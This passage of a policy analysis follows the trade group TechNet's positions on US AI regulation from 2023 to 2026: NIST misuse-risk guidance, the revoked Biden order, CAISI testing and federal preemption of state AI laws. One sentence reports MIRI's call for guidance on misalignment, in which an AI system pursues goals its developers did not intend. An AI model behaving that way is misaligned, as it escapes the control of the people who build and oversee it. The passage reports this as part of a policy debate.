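This reasoning is strong for the most serious dangers. A company that adds a chatbot to its website cannot control what the underlying model learned in training, and it probably lacks the experts to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. TechNet's objection has more force for other kinds of misuse. An app for making fake sexual images may depend on choices its developer and the app store make long after the original model's release.

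Industry groups also wanted the institute to judge marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. The Chamber noted that NTIA had recommended this approach for models whose weights anyone can download. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, also cited NTIA's framework, which weighs benefits as well as risks. The first draft already included instructions for developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker, but it did not name marginal risk as its standard.

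Others thought the draft covered too little. EPIC wanted "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" so that companies would follow the guidance. It also argued that the institute was wrong to exclude bias, because attackers can exploit biases in a model or introduce new ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, welcomed the draft in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). But it said developers would also need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

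The institute released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. A new section set out roles for eight groups. For example, cloud providers could help protect model weights from theft, and platforms that host models could set terms of use and monitor for abuse. Companies that adapt a model could start from the developer's risk information and then manage the risks of their own product. The new draft also applied explicitly to marginal risk, as the trade associations had asked.

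These changes largely met TechNet's objection. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the "clear, actionable recommendations for other actors". But the institute still directed most of its advice at initial developers, and added that they know the most about a model's design and can reduce risks before others build on it. It also said developers may share responsibility with companies further down the supply chain, but did not say who should act when either could prevent the harm.

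The institute accepted comments on the new draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then Trump had revoked the order that called for the guidance.

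## TechNet's response to the revocation in 2025 and its position since

Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of returning to office. That ended the requirement that developers of powerful models share safety test results with the government before release, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The revocation interrupted less work under the rest of the order. Agencies had largely finished the studies and guidance Biden had asked for, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*.

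The revocation did not itself cancel what agencies had already done under the order. OMB's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI stayed in place for the time being, though the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that it expected changes to them. Two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, on data centres and cybersecurity, also remained in force at first.

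Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his goal of American "global AI dominance". He gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda and the advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

The replacement order did not mention NIST or the AI Safety Institute. NIST had published the AI RMF before Biden signed his order, so the review did not cover the framework. The institute was more exposed because the Commerce Department had set it up to support Biden's order.

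The White House said in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies developing and deploying AI. That description fits the reporting duty poorly, since BIS estimated the duty would reach 15 companies at most. It fits OMB's rules for government suppliers somewhat better.

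### TechNet's silence in January 2025

TechNet appears to have issued no statement on the revocation or the replacement order. The list of press releases on its website for 8 January to 26 February 2025 includes none on either (TechNet, 2025). In the week of the revocation, it announced only that StubHub, Torc and Serve Robotics had joined. It did comment on a Biden export rule for AI on 13 January and on an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. Its silence could reflect disagreement among members, caution towards a new president or something else, so it is not evidence of approval or dissent.

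On 18 December 2024, a month before the revocation, TechNet (2024) wrote to David Sacks, Trump's choice as AI adviser. Moore praised Trump's 2019 order on AI as a "vital foundation" and did not ask the incoming administration to keep or revoke Biden's. She asked for a permanent "U.S. AI safety institute or similar non-regulatory entity", with a particular focus on national security. She argued that China and other countries were building their own institutes and would gain influence over standards if the United States left an opening.

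The words "or similar" matter. They allowed Trump to keep the function without keeping Biden's name for it.

### The March 2025 letter

TechNet's fullest early response to the new policy was an 11-page letter on the Action Plan, dated 11 March. In it, TechNet (2025) recommended building on the five aims of Trump's 2019 order: technical standards, research funding, training for workers, access to federal data and computing, and cooperation with allies. The 2019 order was still in force, and standards were also what TechNet had most wanted from Biden, so it could repeat many of its requests without defending a policy Trump had just revoked.

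| | TechNet in 2023 and 2024 | TechNet in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order it praised | Biden's 2023 order; Trump's 2019 order in the letter to Sacks | Trump's 2019 order |
| Definition of AI | AI RMF's, then the OECD's | AI RMF's |
| Testing | A permanent institute for measurement science | Measurement science and voluntary testing; no mention of the institute |
| Independent audits | A mandate would be premature | No stated position on a mandate |
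| State AI laws | Full federal preemption | Federal preemption with some room for states; a moratorium on frontier-model laws |

TechNet had changed its recommended definition of AI twice in about 17 months. It said experts from the AI community had helped develop the AI RMF and that NIST had adapted its definition from existing industry ones. It did not say what was wrong with the OECD's newer version, which fits chatbots better. The practical difference may be small. But Trump's January order used another definition, from a federal statute, so following TechNet's advice would not have been enough to give the government a single definition.

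TechNet also accepted "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models, the most capable ones, if the requirements covered only those most likely to threaten national security. This was closer to Biden's approach than TechNet's October 2023 framework, in which it judged risk by how someone uses a system. But in the same paragraph, it limited oversight to high-risk applications with no existing regulatory structure. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has built an application with it, so this limit could undo much of what TechNet had accepted for frontier models.

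In its 2024 comments to NIST, TechNet had focused on how the agency should write guidance. It now also suggested that the government reward companies with tax credits, deductions or grants if they invested in safety research, took part in voluntary testing or adopted tools to find and reduce bias. It also wanted federal buyers to favour companies with existing agreements for third-party testing of national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements with the AI Safety Institute, so TechNet was still promoting the institute's work without naming it.

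Rewards like these would probably do more to encourage testing by companies already inclined to do it than by companies that expected bad results. TechNet did not estimate the cost of the rewards or explain how officials would avoid paying companies for work they already did.

### Security information in exchange for preemption

The March letter proposed that companies and the federal government voluntarily share what they learned about national security threats and ways to reduce risks, and give each other access "where appropriate". In return, companies would get federal guardrails that displaced restrictive state regulations.

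Biden had required the largest developers to hand over some of this information. After Trump revoked that requirement, they could offer the information as their side of a deal.

Companies could stop sharing information whenever they liked, while states would lose the power to enforce their laws for as long as the federal statute stood. TechNet did not say what companies would have to disclose, or whether preemption would end if they stopped. A handful of developers hold most of the relevant information, but every company subject to the displaced state laws would benefit. Congress could fix some of this by making preemption depend on continued disclosure. It would have to be involved anyway, since a president cannot displace state laws through an agreement with companies.

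TechNet also wanted a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". This was narrower than the full preemption it had requested from Congress and Sacks, and TechNet said states should still be able to address high-risk consumer uses that no existing regulation covered. But the moratorium had no fixed end date, so it would continue indefinitely if the federal government never adopted standards.

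TechNet applauded an agreement between Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn to pause state laws on AI model development. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), FedScoop reported. It remained part of NIST and still had no statutory basis. Voluntary testing continued, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to work with CAISI on testing and research related to national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

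TechNet had asked Sacks for a non-regulatory body that dealt with standards and national security, and CAISI fits that description. In March 2026, TechNet (2026) wrote to CAISI's director, Austin Mayron, about the security of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks using other software. TechNet supported "CAISI's leadership" on this and acknowledged that agents create distinct security problems because they interact with tools and outside data. It wanted developers to design for security from the start and use several layers of defence, and it warned against "premature, overly prescriptive" requirements.

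TechNet also commented on NIST's early draft of a standard for testing and evaluating AI, praising it for letting practitioners design tests to suit particular systems and uses. That flexibility makes sense because a medical tool and a coding agent can fail in completely different ways. But too much flexibility would make results hard to compare, and getting comparable results was one of the main reasons to fund measurement science.

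On 26 February 2026, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill to make the body permanent. The bill would now authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and would create AI testbeds with the national laboratories (Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026)). TechNet endorsed it in a package of nine bills that also covered education, power grids and construction permits. Its short description of the Senate bill mentioned national strategy and standards but not CAISI. TechNet therefore still supports giving CAISI a basis in law, but the 2026 announcement emphasised this much less than the October 2024 letter to Congress did.

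### Support for Trump's AI policies

TechNet's public statements on Trump's main AI policies have been consistently favourable. The administration published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025, which focused on deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). TechNet strongly supported the plan and said it reflected many of the recommendations in the March letter, but did not list them. Some overlap was likely regardless of what TechNet wrote, because the administration had opposed Biden's rules from the start and other industry groups wanted many of the same things.

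In June 2026 Trump signed an order that, according to a report carried by ArcaMax, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Moore praised the order's "collaborative, innovation-driven approach" to cybersecurity. Her 2023 statement had praised parts of Biden's order but did not mention its compulsory reporting. The contrast fits TechNet's preference for voluntary arrangements, though two press statements are weak evidence for it.

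### The AI RMF as a legal defence

TechNet made a more ambitious request in October 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which regulations were holding back AI. TechNet (2025) wanted agencies to accept the AI RMF as a way for companies to demonstrate "due care", or reasonable precautions. NIST would first publish documents matching the parts of its framework to existing legal requirements, then write a model "presumption of adequacy" that regulators could use to recognise companies that followed the framework as meeting key obligations.

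This would considerably change what "voluntary" means, because a company that chose to follow the AI RMF would gain some protection from regulators. TechNet reasonably argued that companies, especially small ones that cannot afford much legal advice, need to know in advance what will satisfy an agency.

A company can follow every step of the AI RMF and still release a harmful product, because the framework describes a process. Elsewhere in the letter, TechNet criticised such rules and asked for performance-based ones that measure results. For example, it said rules for self-driving vehicles should require them to match or beat human drivers' safety record instead of requiring manual controls. A presumption based on the AI RMF would be easier to defend if a company also had to show good results.

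In the same letter, TechNet repeated its call for a moratorium on state frontier-model laws, but now wanted it to last until the government had adopted "a federal regulatory framework" as well as national standards. TechNet also asked the administration to "develop federal regulations", whereas in March it had asked for measurement science and cooperation with industry. It still said that new AI rules should only fill real gaps in existing law.

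### Whether voluntary federal rules justify displacing state law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws. It had the Justice Department set up a task force to contest them, and it cut off certain federal broadband funds to any state whose laws were "onerous", Broadband Breakfast reported. Moore called the order "an important step" and said Congress also needed to act.

TechNet bases its case for preemption on cost and consistency. Companies usually sell the same AI product across the country, so if states define "high-risk AI" differently, a company may have to assess and document one product several times. TechNet's *Get the Facts*, published in late 2025, says that a well-written federal law would still let states protect children, privacy and consumers and punish discrimination.

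The argument is plausible, but TechNet has offered little evidence of how large the costs are. In October 2025 it said legislators had introduced over 1,000 state AI bills that year. It also complained of conflicting definitions, but didn't name a state law that contained a conflicting definition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, counted 1,134 bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law.

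CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate gives almost no information about what companies spend on complying with state laws. Early in 2025, TechNet had cited a cost of more than $1 trillion over ten years from differing state laws on privacy rather than AI.

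TechNet also cited a poll it ran with Morning Consult, which it said showed strong support for a single national standard, though people who support a single standard may also want it to be binding.

In May 2025 the National Consumer Law Center (2025) published a letter warning that the preemption language then before Congress would block state attorneys general from enforcing their own states' laws. TechNet's later assurances about consumer protection partly address this concern, but whether they hold depends on the text Congress passes.

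In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a group of organisations that support whistleblowers said insiders at AI developers had exposed serious risks and helped bring about safeguards in the states. They cited a June 2024 public warning by more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation could keep insiders quiet. If employees are afraid to report problems, a federal system that depends on companies volunteering information may miss the most important ones. The public may also see little of what companies do volunteer, because the National Cyber Director told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Miller (2026) in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

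The critics' case is strongest for laws on developing frontier models, the area where TechNet wanted its moratorium. Existing laws cover discrimination by AI, but they rarely require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and since January 2025 no executive order has required developers to report such tests. Preemption could therefore remove the only binding duties of this kind, such as Illinois's audit requirement.

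TechNet can reasonably reply that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a different one for each state. But rules on audits and disclosure mostly require extra reports and rarely require a different model, and a company can often satisfy several states by meeting the strictest requirements.

A more basic weakness in TechNet's argument is that a binding national rule would reduce the costs of differing state rules just as well as a voluntary one. Consistency is a good reason for Congress to write a single standard, but not a reason to make compliance voluntary.

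The revocation may have encouraged states to act. In January 2025, DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025) predicted more state laws and lawsuits "aimed at filling the void". By TechNet's count, state bills had already multiplied while Biden's order was in force, so the revocation cannot explain that earlier growth. But it did weaken the argument that the federal government was already dealing with the largest models.

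Some supporters of preemption have proposed a time limit. *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, published by the R Street Institute in January 2026, asked Congress to displace certain state laws temporarily while it wrote a lasting framework. A time limit would at least keep the gap from becoming permanent if Congress never passed that framework.

### Bills that combine preemption with binding duties

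On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered states more in return for displacing their laws. It would displace state laws on AI development for three years, but also require frontier developers to file reports and undergo third-party audits. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, says the draft also included possible civil penalties and protection for whistleblowers. FedScoop reported that it would establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it for three years. The 2024 House bill had specified $10 million for a single year.

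Moore said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules, and the next month she called it "a constructive starting point". She did not object to the audits in either statement, although TechNet had opposed a mandate in 2023. This suggests that TechNet may now accept some binding duties in exchange for a national framework. The lack of an objection is not an endorsement, however, and TechNet may have raised objections in private.

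Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order had used for its reporting requirement. TechNet had criticised such thresholds in October 2025, when it objected to an export rule that defined frontier models mainly by size and training computation. Moore still welcomed the bill as part of "the continued evolution of the conversation".

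As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", which would set a minimum level of protection in every state but let more protective state laws survive. Companies would still face different rules in states that went further. TechNet issued its July statement before this change, so the statement does not show whether the group would accept a floor.

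The federal government has continued to rely on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on frontier model safety, and that same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by the same team). TechNet will need some Democratic votes to get a national framework through Congress, and a bill that displaced state laws without adding binding federal duties would probably struggle to win them.
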